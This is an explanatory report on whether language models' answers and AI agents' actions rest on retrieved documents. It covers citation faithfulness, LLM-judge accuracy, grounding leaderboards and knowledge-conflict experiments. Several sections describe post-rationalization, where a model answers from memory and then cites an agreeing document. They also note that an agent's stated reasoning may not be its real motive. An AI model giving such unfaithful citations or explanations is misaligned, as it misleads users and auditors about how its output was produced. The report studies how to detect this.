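# Faithfulness of language models to retrieved evidence and the auditing of AI agents' decisions

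## What it means for an answer or an action to rest on evidence

A large language model is a program that writes text using patterns learned from a large body of training text. Companies use these models to answer questions from documents, as in AI search engines and customer help desks. They also build them into AI agents, which are programs that act on a person's behalf by searching files, sending messages or issuing payments. In either use, someone may later want to know whether the evidence given to the model justified what it wrote or did, and whether the model relied on that evidence at all. These questions are different, because an answer can agree perfectly with a document that had no part in producing it, but a good deal of research has treated them as one.

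### How documents and tool results reach a model

A model with no documents in front of it has only its *parametric memory*, meaning what it can state from its training alone. (The parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.) That memory contains nothing about events after training, and Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, point out that even the largest models struggle with facts that their training text rarely mentioned. The usual remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the name for a model that combined parametric memory with a searchable store of text, which people could inspect and could replace when the world changed. A typical system now works like this:

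1. The operator cuts a collection of documents into short passages and builds a search index over them.
2. When a question arrives, a search program picks the few passages that match it best (five, in many experiments).
3. The system puts those passages into the model's *context*, the text that the model has before it while it writes, together with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages.
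4. The model writes the answer.

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, notes that standard RAG does not produce citations unless developers add them. It also notes that systems differ in when they find their sources. The most common design, in 73 of the papers, retrieves documents before the model writes. Other systems look for documents that fit what the model has already written, or let the model search partway through a sentence.

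An agent also retrieves, but as one action among many, in a cycle called the *agent loop*. Many agents follow the pattern described in *ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022). The model reads its context and writes a *thought*, a short piece of reasoning about what to do next. It then names an action, such as a web search or a lookup in a booking database. A tool carries out the action, the surrounding program adds the result to the context, and the cycle repeats with the longer context. Actions, unlike thoughts, can have effects outside the model, such as moving money. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, explains that an unexpected result can change the model's next thought, so the agent can correct its course without outside help, which it could not do if it wrote everything in one go. The ordered record of inputs, thoughts, tool calls and results is the agent's *trace*.

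### Truth, support, citation and influence

Suppose an airline runs its help desk on a RAG system. A customer asks about a refund 45 days after purchase, and the system retrieves the airline's policy, which allows refund requests within 90 days. The model also learned a 30-day rule from other airlines' web pages in its training text. Researchers call such a contradiction between a supplied document and parametric memory a *knowledge conflict*. The model replies, "Yes, you can still request a refund, because our limit is 90 days," and cites the policy.

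Whether that reply is true depends on what the airline does. If the airline cut the period to 30 days last week and nobody updated the file, the model has read the document correctly but told the customer something false. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* that correctly citing a document that contains false information still produces a wrong answer.

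*Support* is a narrower notion. A document supports a claim if the claim follows from it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) tests this by asking whether an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the document and s is the claim. The test deliberately ignores whether P is right, but it allows for inference. In the paper's example, a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out. The help desk's reply needs a similar inference. The policy alone supports "our limit is 90 days", but it contains nothing about this customer, so supporting "you can still request a refund" also requires the purchase date and a calculation of how many days have passed since then.

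A claim can have support somewhere in the context and still carry the wrong citation. If the system had also retrieved the baggage rules and the reply cited those, the customer would follow the citation and find nothing about refunds. *Citation correctness* means that the cited document itself supports the claim. A wrong citation is easy to miss when the claim and the cited document share words. Wallat and colleagues imagine a model writing that Berlin is the capital of Germany and citing a document about Berlin's nightlife.

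Whether a source supports a reply does not depend on how the reply was produced. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call the search for supporting sources "corroborative" attribution, and observe that the same sources would still corroborate the output if a different model produced it. "Contributive" attribution looks for the sources that influenced the output, so it depends on the model. Their formal definition of contributive attribution concerns training data and compares the model with one trained without the source in question. For a retrieved document, the comparison takes much less computation, because one can change the document and ask the same model again.

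Wallat and colleagues put support and influence together in their definition of *citation faithfulness*. Let $s$ be a statement in the answer, $c$ the claim that it expresses, and $A$ the set of documents that the system retrieved. A citation that links $s$ to a document $a_j$ is faithful if

- $a_j$ belongs to $A$,
- $a_j$ supports $c$, and
- $a_j$ causally affected $c$.

The definition distinguishes $s$ from $c$ because citation markers often attach to fragments. The words "90 days" alone are too little for any document to support; the claim they express is that this airline accepts refund requests for 90 days. The definition does not require truth, so a perfectly faithful citation can lead to an outdated policy.

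If the model took the 90 days from the policy, its citation is faithful. Suppose instead that the training text included an old copy of this airline's website, so that the model remembers 90 days rather than 30. It writes the same sentence from memory, finds that the policy agrees, and cites it. This is *post-rationalization*, which Wallat and colleagues looked for by planting phrases from a model's answers in other documents. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and comparing the reply with the policy can't reveal this, because the customer sees the same words and the same citation marker in both cases.

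If the model has the 30-day memory again, it may instead write, "No, you had to ask within 30 days," and still cite the policy. The policy doesn't support that answer, and anyone who opens it can see this.

### Why influence matters if the answer is right

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe a citation marker as a promise about provenance, which a post-rationalized reply breaks even when the answer from memory happens to be right. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, go further and argue that a passage cannot confirm a claim it agrees with but did not produce. That seems too strong for the customer on day 45. She can open the policy and find the 90-day rule there, and the rule holds however the model arrived at its answer.

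Answering from memory becomes a problem when the documents change. If the airline shortens its limit to 60 days and another customer writes on day 75, a model that reads the policy will refuse, while a model that answers from memory will promise a refund that the airline no longer gives. An operator who had checked only that past replies agreed with the policy would have no warning of this. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should leave the citation out or name "model memory" as its source.

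Influence is also the hardest of the four properties to define. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their causal condition is abstract and propose two requirements that are more concrete. First, adding irrelevant documents should not change what the model cites, as long as the answer stays the same. Second, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, either the statement or the process that produced it should change. For instance, the model might rely on another document or its memory instead. They did not test the second requirement, saying that this would take more insight into the model's internal process than current techniques allow.

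Abbas and colleagues turn the same idea into a working definition. They replace a value throughout the retrieved passages with a false one, ask again, and count a claim as coming from memory if the model still reports the original value. In the airline's case, one would change 90 to 40 everywhere in the policy and repeat the question from day 45. The model should now refuse if it relies on the policy it was given, but will still say yes if it relies on a memorized 90-day limit. The method is attractive because it requires no guesses about the model's inner workings. However, the wording of Wallat and colleagues' requirement reveals a gap. A model might use the real policy the first time, then fall back on memory because the edited policy is implausible. The test would attribute both answers to memory, though only the second came from it.

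### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Much of the literature uses "faithfulness" for support alone. Es and colleagues call an answer faithful if its claims can be inferred from the context. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, judges faithfulness only by whether the answer stays within what the context supports, so omissions and refusals count as unhelpful but not unfaithful. Other papers use the word in a sense closer to influence, which they don't quite define. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of geographic questions, faithfulness to the supplied context includes not overriding it with parametric recall, and the paper stresses that a model may fail to use the right information even when the context contains it.

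An older usage of "faithful" comes from research on explaining models' predictions. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces people, from a faithful one, which accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Wallat and colleagues apply this sense to citations, which they regard as a model's explanation of its own answer. The remembered 90-day reply is therefore faithful as Es and colleagues use the word, but not as Jacovi and Goldberg do.

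From here on, "support" means that a claim follows from a document, "citation correctness" means that the cited document supports the claim, and "citation faithfulness" means that the cited document both supports the claim and influenced it. When a paper calls its measure of support "faithfulness", this report uses "support" instead.

### When the output is an action

Suppose the airline replaces its help desk with an agent that can decide refund cases. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up her booking, finds that she bought the ticket 45 days ago and retrieves the policy. It then reasons that the request falls outside the 30-day window, closes the case as refused and sends her an email that cites the policy.

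An action cannot be true or false, but the claims it rests on can. This refusal rests on two claims: that the purchase is 45 days old, which is true, and that the limit is 30 days, which is false. The refusal is supported only if the policy and the booking record together justify it, and they do not. The email cites the right document for a refund decision, but that document contradicts the email. The agent's thought about a 30-day window suggests that its memory, not the policy, influenced the decision, but does not establish this, because the thought is itself text that the model wrote. Rerunning the case with a 30-day or 20-day limit written into the policy would not help much, because an agent that read the policy and one that relied on memory would both refuse. It is more useful to test requests that the remembered rule and the written policy treat differently, such as this one, and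 to check whether any edit to the policy changes the decision.

If the same customer had made the request on day 120, the policy would have justified the refusal and the email would have cited the policy correctly. An agent working from the remembered 30-day rule would then produce exactly the same case file as one that had read the 90-day limit. An auditor who sampled only requests made after day 90 would find no fault, even though any customer who asked between day 31 and day 90 could still be wrongly refused.

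Agents can also depart from the evidence at more points. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of agents that search in several rounds, examines three of these: whether each search follows from a gap in the preceding reasoning, whether the reasoning properly uses the information just retrieved, and whether everything gathered supports the final answer. The refund agent went wrong at the second point, because its next thought did not properly use the policy it had retrieved. Another agent might refuse without opening the policy, and its refusal would then have no retrieved document to rest on.

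### What kinds of evidence can answer these questions

Judging whether a document supports a claim requires only the claim and the document, so a person can do it, and so can an entailment model (a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another) or a second language model. Outside auditors of AI search products make the same comparison when they collect answers and open the cited pages. This comparison cannot show whether the model took its answer from the document or from memory. To find out, researchers run controlled experiments that change the documents and check whether the answer changes, or they take measurements inside the model. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) traced the decision to attach a citation to particular components of one open model and found that the decision relied heavily on shallow cues such as matching entities. For agents, the trace gives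 the order in which results arrived and actions followed, and the stated reasoning gives a motive that may not be the real one. Both are much more useful if the operator has protected the records against loss and alteration, which is part of what makes a system auditable. Checks made before an answer appears or a payment goes out can stop an unsupported step, and their logs record what evidence was present at that moment. After a real failure, investigators can use only the records that were kept.

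## Scoring whether the documents support the answer

To measure support, evaluators usually split the answer into claims, pair each claim with the documents that should support it, have a judge decide whether the claim follows from them, and average the verdicts. Human judges are slow and expensive, so the large published comparisons use programs. Each step involves choices, and some of these change the final score by more than ten points for the same answers.

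### From an answer to a score

Suppose a customer asks the airline's help desk how her refund would work. The system retrieves the refund policy, her booking record, the baggage rules and a page about payments, and replies with four statements.

| Statement | Cited documents | Does the citation support it? |
|---|---|---|
| You can request a refund for 90 days after purchase. | refund policy | yes |
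| You bought your ticket on 3 March. | booking record, baggage rules | yes, through the booking record alone |
| We send refunds to the card you paid with. | payments page | yes |
| The money will arrive within five working days. | payments page | no |

The simplest measure, which Es and colleagues use in *Ragas*, ignores the citations:

$$\text{supported share} = \frac{\text{claims that the retrieved documents support}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

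If none of the four documents mentions five working days, the reply scores 3/4.

Each sentence in this example makes one claim, but real sentences often make several. "You bought your ticket on 3 March and paid by card" could be half right, and a judge who must accept or reject the whole sentence can't record that. Evaluators therefore often have a language model rewrite the answer as a list of short claims that make sense on their own. The score then depends on how finely the model divides the answer, and no rule sets this. If the model split the first statement into "the airline accepts refund requests" and "the limit is 90 days", the reply would score 4/5 instead of 3/4.

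For citations, the usual formulas come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Let the answer consist of statements $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and let $C_i$ be the set of documents that $s_i$ cites. Write $\phi(D, s) = 1$ if the documents in $D$, taken together, support $s$, and $\phi(D, s) = 0$ if they do not or if $D$ is empty. Then

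$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(C_i, s_i).$$

Precision concerns the individual citations. A citation of document $d$ for statement $s_i$ is superfluous if $d$ does not support $s_i$ by itself and the other documents in $C_i$ support $s_i$ without it. A citation counts as good if its statement has full support and the citation is not superfluous, and

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{good citations}}{\text{all citations}}.$$

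In the example, the cited documents support three of the four statements, so recall is 3/4. The reply contains five citations. The citation to the baggage rules is superfluous, and the citation for the last statement fails because that statement lacks support, so precision is 3/5.

The definition of "superfluous" has two conditions so that useful citations don't lower precision. Neither the policy nor the booking record supports "You can still request a refund" alone, but the sentence is no longer supported if either is removed, so both citations count as good. If two documents each state the 90-day limit in full, the reply can cite both without losing precision. A model could raise its recall by attaching every document to every sentence, but the superfluous citations would lower its precision.

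Recall and the supported share can also differ. Suppose the refund policy does promise payment within five working days, in a paragraph near the end. The supported share rises to 4/4, because a retrieved document now supports the claim. Citation recall stays at 3/4, because the reply cited the payments page instead.

### Should the judge see only the cited passages?

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that support from the cited source is a poor proxy for citation quality, and that a judge should also consider the other retrieved passages, the user's question and the rest of the answer.

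This could matter for the five-day promise, because a judge who reads only the payments page will correctly reject the citation but cannot tell whether the model put its marker in the wrong place or made up the promise. The airline would want to treat those failures differently. A judge with only the cited passage also cannot tell when the system had a better source, such as the policy itself instead of an old newsletter that repeats it. The ALCE formula also counts an uncited closing such as "I hope this helps" against recall.

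The narrow test is still worth keeping because the customer will open the page that the reply cites and may have no access to anything else the system retrieved. A judge with the full set of documents might accept a claim because of a page that the customer will never see. It seems best to run both tests, since the cases where they disagree are mostly misplaced citations. On the open web, the first check is whether the cited source exists. HalluHard, a benchmark described in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, scores this separately from support.

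### Entailment models and LLM judges

Either an entailment model or an LLM judge can supply $\phi$. An entailment model takes a document and a claim and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, and the evaluator chooses a threshold to turn that number into a verdict. These models can be small and cheap to run, but training them requires many examples of faulty claims. MiniCheck's developers had GPT-4 write the faulty examples for their entailment model. An LLM judge needs no special training. It reads the document, the answer and written instructions, and it can give reasons for its verdict. However, it usually costs more per answer, and rewording the instructions can change its accuracy.

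Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared the two kinds on four collections of summaries in which people had marked hallucinations, meaning content that the source contradicts or does not support. Most of the team worked at Vectara, a company that sells RAG software and its own detector, HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model). They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty summaries that the judge catches and the share of sound ones that it clears. Random guessing scores 50%. The table gives averages over the four collections. The LLM judges in the "whole summary" column all used the same prompt, taken from Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark.

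| Judge | Kind | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110 million parameters) | entailment model | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion) | entailment model | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | LLM judge | 67.8% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | LLM judge | 72.3% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 73.0% | 76.6% |
| o3-mini-high | LLM judge | 72.1% | 75.0% |

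The largest LLM judges scored highest, but only by a small margin. Bespoke-MiniCheck came within about three points of GPT-4o, and the much smaller HHEM beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama on whole summaries. The prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. Changing it raised the score of Qwen 2.5, an open model with 72 billion parameters, from 67.4% to 75.3%. Every combination of model and prompt averaged below 78%.

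Splitting summaries into claims helped the small Llama a great deal, but, somewhat surprisingly, GPT-4o and o3-mini-high did better when given the whole summary. The LLM judges also had different instructions in the two conditions, so splitting may not explain the whole difference. Splitting may have hurt the latter two models because small mistakes add up. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of sound claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one claim in 26% of perfectly sound ten-claim summaries, because $1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 0.26$. Splitting can also separate a claim from the sentence that explains what "it" or "that year" refers to.

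### Cases on which people disagree

Researchers test these judges against human verdicts, which are less clear-cut than the word "accuracy" suggests. FaithBench, one of the four collections, contains summaries that ten models wrote of 75 articles. Bao and colleagues (2025) chose articles on which automatic detectors had disagreed. Their annotators called a hallucination "unwanted" if the summary contradicted the article or added something with no backing, "benign" if general knowledge supported the addition but the article did not contain it, and "questionable" if they could not tell. If an article mentions a summit in Paris and the summary adds that Paris is the capital of France, the addition is benign.

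Tamber and colleagues gave each of the 750 summaries the most severe label that a majority of its annotators had chosen. This produced 396 unwanted, 67 questionable, 84 benign and 203 consistent summaries. The share of faulty summaries depends on which labels count as faults. It is 53% if only the unwanted summaries count, 62% with the questionable ones and 73% with the benign ones as well.

The original FaithBench evaluation grouped benign summaries with the consistent ones and questionable summaries with the unwanted ones. Tamber and colleagues left out both the benign and questionable groups when they compared judges, because they considered them ambiguous. That is a fair way to test a judge on clear cases, but an operator's real traffic will include unclear ones that the judge will also have to handle. Whether to count benign additions depends on the purpose of the score. A correct aside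 about Paris does a newspaper reader no harm, but someone who wants to know whether an answer keeps to its documents should count it, since a benign addition is a fairly direct sign that the model has drawn on its parametric memory.

Reporting the categories separately would let readers apply their own rule, but automatic judges are not yet good at telling the categories apart. When Tamber and colleagues had their best judge sort summaries as consistent, benign or unwanted, it correctly labeled only 10 of the 84 benign ones. It labeled 51 of them consistent and 23 unwanted.

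That judge, FaithJudge, is the paper's main proposal. Before grading a summary, it is given other models' summaries of the same article, with annotators' notes on which words were faulty and what the article says instead. With nine annotated summaries, o3-mini-high reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench's clear cases, compared with 68.8% at best without them. It caught 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries (81%) and cleared 176 of the 203 consistent ones (87%). More examples mainly helped it catch faults, but also slightly increased false alarms.

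Different models probably make mistakes on the same passages in an article, and if so, the notes work somewhat like an answer key. FaithJudge therefore suits a leaderboard, where every new model summarizes the same articles. It is much less useful to a help desk, which would have to pay people to annotate answers about each new policy before the judge could grade the rest.

FaithJudge's better verdicts on single summaries also gave a better ranking of models. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, FaithJudge reversed the human annotations' order for six, while Vectara's older leaderboard, which used HHEM, reversed it for 16. The comparison is somewhat unfair to HHEM because it was among the detectors whose disagreements determined which articles went into FaithBench, so the collection contains many cases that are hard for HHEM.

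### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

A judge with known error rates can still give a usable estimate, in the same way that epidemiologists estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let $p$ be the true share of faulty answers and $q$ the share that the judge flags. Let $a$ be the share of faulty answers that it catches, and $b$ the share of sound answers that it clears. The flags consist of the faulty answers that it catches and the sound answers that it wrongly rejects:

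$$q = pa + (1-p)(1-b), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q - (1-b)}{a - (1-b)}.$$

Suppose the judge flags 15% of the help desk's answers, catches 80% of real errors and clears 90% of sound answers. Then

$$p = \frac{0.15 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} \approx 0.07.$$

The true error rate is about 7%, less than half of what the judge reported. In a thousand answers, roughly 71 are faulty, and the judge flags 57 of them. It also flags 93 of the 929 sound answers, so withholding every flagged answer from customers would block more sound answers than faulty ones.

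The estimate depends heavily on $b$. If the judge clears 94% of sound answers, the same 15% of flags implies a true rate of 12%. If it clears 86%, the true rate is 1.5%. An operator who measured $b$ on 200 sound answers would have a margin of error of about four points, so the measurement would be compatible with this whole range. When errors are rare, most of the effort should therefore go into measuring how often the judge rejects sound answers. The formula can even give a negative result, for example if this judge flagged only 8% of answers. Unless that happened by chance, it would mean that the judge's error rates on these answers differ from the measured ones.

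By the same algebra, a weak judge makes models look more alike than they are. If $a$ and $b$ are the same for two models, the difference between their flagged shares is $(a + b - 1)$ times the true difference. For the judge above, the factor is 0.7, so a true gap of ten points appears as seven. For a judge with a balanced accuracy of 66%, about what the open version of HHEM averaged on whole summaries, the factor is 0.32 and the same gap appears as about three points.

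Replacing the judge changes $a$ and $b$, and so changes every score. Tamber and colleagues measured this effect by having three models grade the same 511 answers from each of three models, with human-annotated examples to guide them. When o3-mini-high graded its own answers, it found 64 faulty. Gemini 2.0 Flash found 29 in the same set and Llama 4 Maverick found 94, so the measured error rate was 13%, 6% or 18% depending on the judge. The order of the models hardly changed. All three judges, including Llama 4 Maverick itself, put Llama 4 Maverick last, and they disagreed only about the order of two closely matched models at the top. This is mild evidence against judges favouring their own output, but three models are too few to settle the matter. The stable order also suggests that a leaderboard's ranking is more reliable than its percentages.

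### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Grounding v2, the second version of Google's benchmark for support. Human raters wrote requests about documents from fields such as finance, medicine and law, the longest about 32,000 tokens (somewhat more than 20,000 English words). The tasks include answering questions, summarizing and rewriting, and each comes with an instruction to use only the document. Raters avoided requests that call for mathematics or logical reasoning, so the benchmark leaves out questions roughly like whether day 45 falls within the refund period.

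Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, grade every answer as a whole. An answer passes only if every claim that needs support has it, which is stricter than averaging over claims. A model that supports each claim 98% of the time would pass about two-thirds of the time on answers with 20 claims. The benchmark's score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

A model could do well under this rule by saying very little. If asked to explain from a financial report why revenue fell, it might reply that the company "faced challenges", which the report supports. The judges therefore also decide whether each answer properly addresses the request, and they fail evasive answers.

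In December 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. The margins of error were two to three points. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it was much better at answering factual questions from memory (76.4% against 63.2%), so knowing more evidently does not make a model better at keeping to a document. By 25 March 2026 GPT-5.2 had taken the lead with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that follows such rankings.

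The judges' error rates make it doubtful that the best models still add something unsupported to a quarter of their answers. Cheng and colleagues tested many possible judges on 320 answers that people had already rated, about a fifth of them ungrounded. We can use the precision and recall they published to calculate how often each judge passed grounded and ungrounded answers. The table includes the three judges from the benchmark's first version, which used the same requests.

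| Judge | Passed grounded answers | Passed ungrounded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 99% | 85% |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 88% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 79% | 72% |
| *Average, version 1* | *89%* | *76%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 83% | 51% |
| GPT-5 (version 2) | 73% | 32% |
| *Average, version 2* | *78%* | *42%* |

If these rates held on the benchmark, a model whose answers were always fully supported would score about 78%. The leading score of 76% would then be close to the maximum, and most of the remaining 24% would be supported answers that the judges rejected.

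The new judges are clearly better than the old ones, which passed three-quarters of ungrounded answers and so gave good and bad models similar scores. But scores from the two versions can't be compared. A model whose answers are 90% grounded would score about 87% with the old judges and 74% with the new ones. Someone who didn't know the judges had changed would think the model had become much worse.

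These rates are too uncertain to calculate a corrected score for each model. They rest on only 68 ungrounded answers, which leaves a margin of error of more than ten points in the right-hand column. They would also give an absurd result for o3, whose 36.2% is below the 42% that a model with no grounded answers should get. More plausibly, the judges failed many of o3's answers as evasive, or were stricter with o3 than with the answers in the test, but it is unclear from the combined score which happened. Both judges are also ranked on the leaderboard. Cheng and colleagues chose judges from two different companies because models tend to rate their own output more highly, but averaging the judges' scores only reduces this bias.

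### Vectara's leaderboard

Since 2023 Vectara has ranked models by how often their summaries of short articles contain unsupported content, with HHEM as the judge. Half of the original articles had fewer than about 217 words. As models improved, their scores bunched together at the top, and Vectara replaced the collection in late 2025. *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard* describes the new collection, which has more than 7,700 articles instead of 1,000. Some run to 32,000 tokens, and about half are difficult texts such as the manual for a microprocessor. Each model receives an article with instructions to summarize it using only that text and without inferring anything. HHEM gives the summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals do not count, but Vectara publishes each model's answer rate so readers can spot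 models that avoid hard articles.

Error rates rose sharply on the new collection. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

Vectara attributes the rise to harder articles. This is probably mostly right, since within the new collection rates were higher for complex articles and tended to be higher for long ones. The material can matter a lot even when the judge stays the same. In FaithJudge's results, GPT-4o's error rate was 5% on question answering, 20% on descriptions of businesses written from structured data and 40% on the FaithBench articles. But Vectara also changed the instructions and now uses its commercial version of HHEM, whereas the leaderboard Tamber and colleagues described ran on the open version. Long technical texts may be harder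 for the judge as well as for the models, and the announcement gives no error rates for the commercial HHEM.

The lowest score on the list puts an upper limit on HHEM's false alarm rate for that model. If a judge is more likely to flag a faulty summary than a sound one, its false alarm rate can't exceed the share of summaries it flags. HHEM flagged 3.3% of Flash Lite's summaries, so it wrongly rejected at most 3.3% of that model's sound ones. If the same limit holds for Gemini 3 Pro, false alarms can't explain all of the 13.6% flagged, and by the correction formula at least a tenth of that model's summaries were faulty. But the limit may not hold, because a model that rephrases more freely, or draws conclusions despite the instructions, may get more false alarms than one that copies sentences. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that copying the article word for word would earn a perfect score.

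Vectara also has a business interest in the results. It sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, recommends both at the end of its announcement, and benefits if customers believe that even the best models make many mistakes. It does not publish the articles, which stops developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement. However, the researchers who reported that HHEM ranked models less accurately than their new method were mostly Vectara's own staff, which would be surprising if the company only wanted to promote its product.

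Gemini 3 Pro thus failed 31% of the time by Google's measure and 13.6% of the time by Vectara's. The two figures are compatible because the measures use different documents, tasks and judges, and treat evasive answers differently. Neither figure predicts how often the model would mislead the airline's customers. To estimate that, the airline would have to have people check a random sample of a few hundred of its own replies against the documents. The results would also show how far it can trust an automatic judge to check the rest.

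## Experiments that set a document against what the model remembers

A good support score does not show whether the model read the airline's 90-day limit or remembered it. To find out which source a model relies on, researchers deliberately create a knowledge conflict. They record the model's answer without a document, edit a document to give a different answer, and ask again with the edited document. If the model now gives the document's answer, that suggests it relied on the document, while repeating its original answer suggests it relied on memory, but quite often it gives neither answer.

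### Swapping the answer in a document

The best-known form of the experiment is *entity substitution*, from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* by Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021). A program replaces every mention of the answer in a passage with another name, date or number. One passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. After the program changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", the model still answered "Germany" when asked who the US fought in the First World War.

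They did not ask the questions without a passage first, as later researchers did. Instead, they counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and compared how often it gave the original answer ($p_o$) and the substitute ($p_s$) after the swap:

$$\text{memorization ratio} = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

A model trained on questions that people had typed into Google rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases. For a model trained on news questions, that figure reached 75%. The ratio counts only original and substitute answers, so a model that gives the original 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30% has a ratio of 29%. Larger models had higher ratios, but training on altered passages almost eliminated the problem.

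Those were small models built only to answer questions. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) ran the experiment on six general-purpose models, using 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. It also varied the size of the error, multiplying most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and changing names slightly, significantly or comically. In one example, GPT-4o without a document gave the maximum daily dose of a drug as 20 mg. It switched to the correct figure of 30 mg when the document contained it, and to 45 mg when the document was altered to give that figure, but it returned to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

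Models generally accepted the document's value less often the further it lay from their own answer, and models that were more confident in their first answer were also less likely to change it. When only the remembered answer was right, GPT-4o kept it 33% of the time and took the document's wrong answer 61% of the time, while Claude Opus kept it 59% of the time and took the wrong one 31%. When only the document was right, both models followed it in about 90% of cases. Averaged across the two situations, Claude Opus was right 74% of the time and GPT-4o 62%. A model that always followed the document, or always ignored it, would score 50%.

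### MemoReason

Neither experiment shows how much a model relies on prior knowledge of the subject when it reads an ordinary document. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with matched pairs of documents. The researchers took the introductions of 100 articles, mostly from Wikipedia and on well-known topics, and made ten fictitious versions of each by replacing every name, number and date. Written rules kept the new text coherent. For example, the numbers of injured and dead still added up to the total casualties, and events stayed in the same order. In one fictitious text, a place called Velanthor gains its freedom in 1938 and the "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" forms in 1949, and the model must work out how many years passed between the two.

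Each document has 12 questions. Some are *extractive*, so the text states the answer outright, and the others require arithmetic, reasoning about time or another inference. The replacement changes the answer to a third of the questions and leaves the answer to another third the same. The document does not contain the answer to the rest, and the model should decline to answer them. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the material, and 15 people checked it over about 200 hours, correcting almost half of the question-answer pairs.

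The table shows how nine models did on extractive questions whose answers changed. The accuracies are calculated from the error counts and score changes that Tighidet and colleagues published. The last column gives the average over the four question types for questions that a model should decline.

| Model | Extractive, real document | Extractive, fictitious document | Change in correct refusals (points) |
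|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95.9% | −2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 92.2% | −2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 99% | 92.0% | +1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99% | 94.0% | −1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 98% | 92.6% | +2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 99% | 94.8% | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 96.1% | 0 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 97% | 87.7% | −5 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 93% | 87.0% | +3 |

All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents, and the drop was statistically significant for six of them. On questions that required reasoning, all nine dropped significantly, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. A test on famous subjects therefore overstates how well a model will read unfamiliar material, such as most company documents.

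The fully fictitious documents do not create a knowledge conflict, because no model has memories of Velanthor. A closer test kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. On reasoning questions, four models had a "shortcut rate" of 2% to 3.2%. This rate is meant to show how often a wrong answer is the remembered one, but it may understate that, because it is averaged over all questions and counts a question with no mistakes as zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 307 mistakes on 300 questions with ten versions each. Its rate of 2.84% is equivalent to about 8.5 questions on which every mistake was the remembered answer. Each of those questions could account for one to ten mistakes, so between 3% and 28% of Sonnet's mistakes may have come straight from memory. Even 28% of its mistakes would be fewer than 3% of its 3,000 answers, so Sonnet seldom replaced a value in the document with a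 remembered one.

This is far less resistance than ClashEval found, but the two results are hard to compare. Tighidet and colleagues told the models to use only the document and kept replacement values close to the originals, while ClashEval used a standard RAG prompt and included absurd values.

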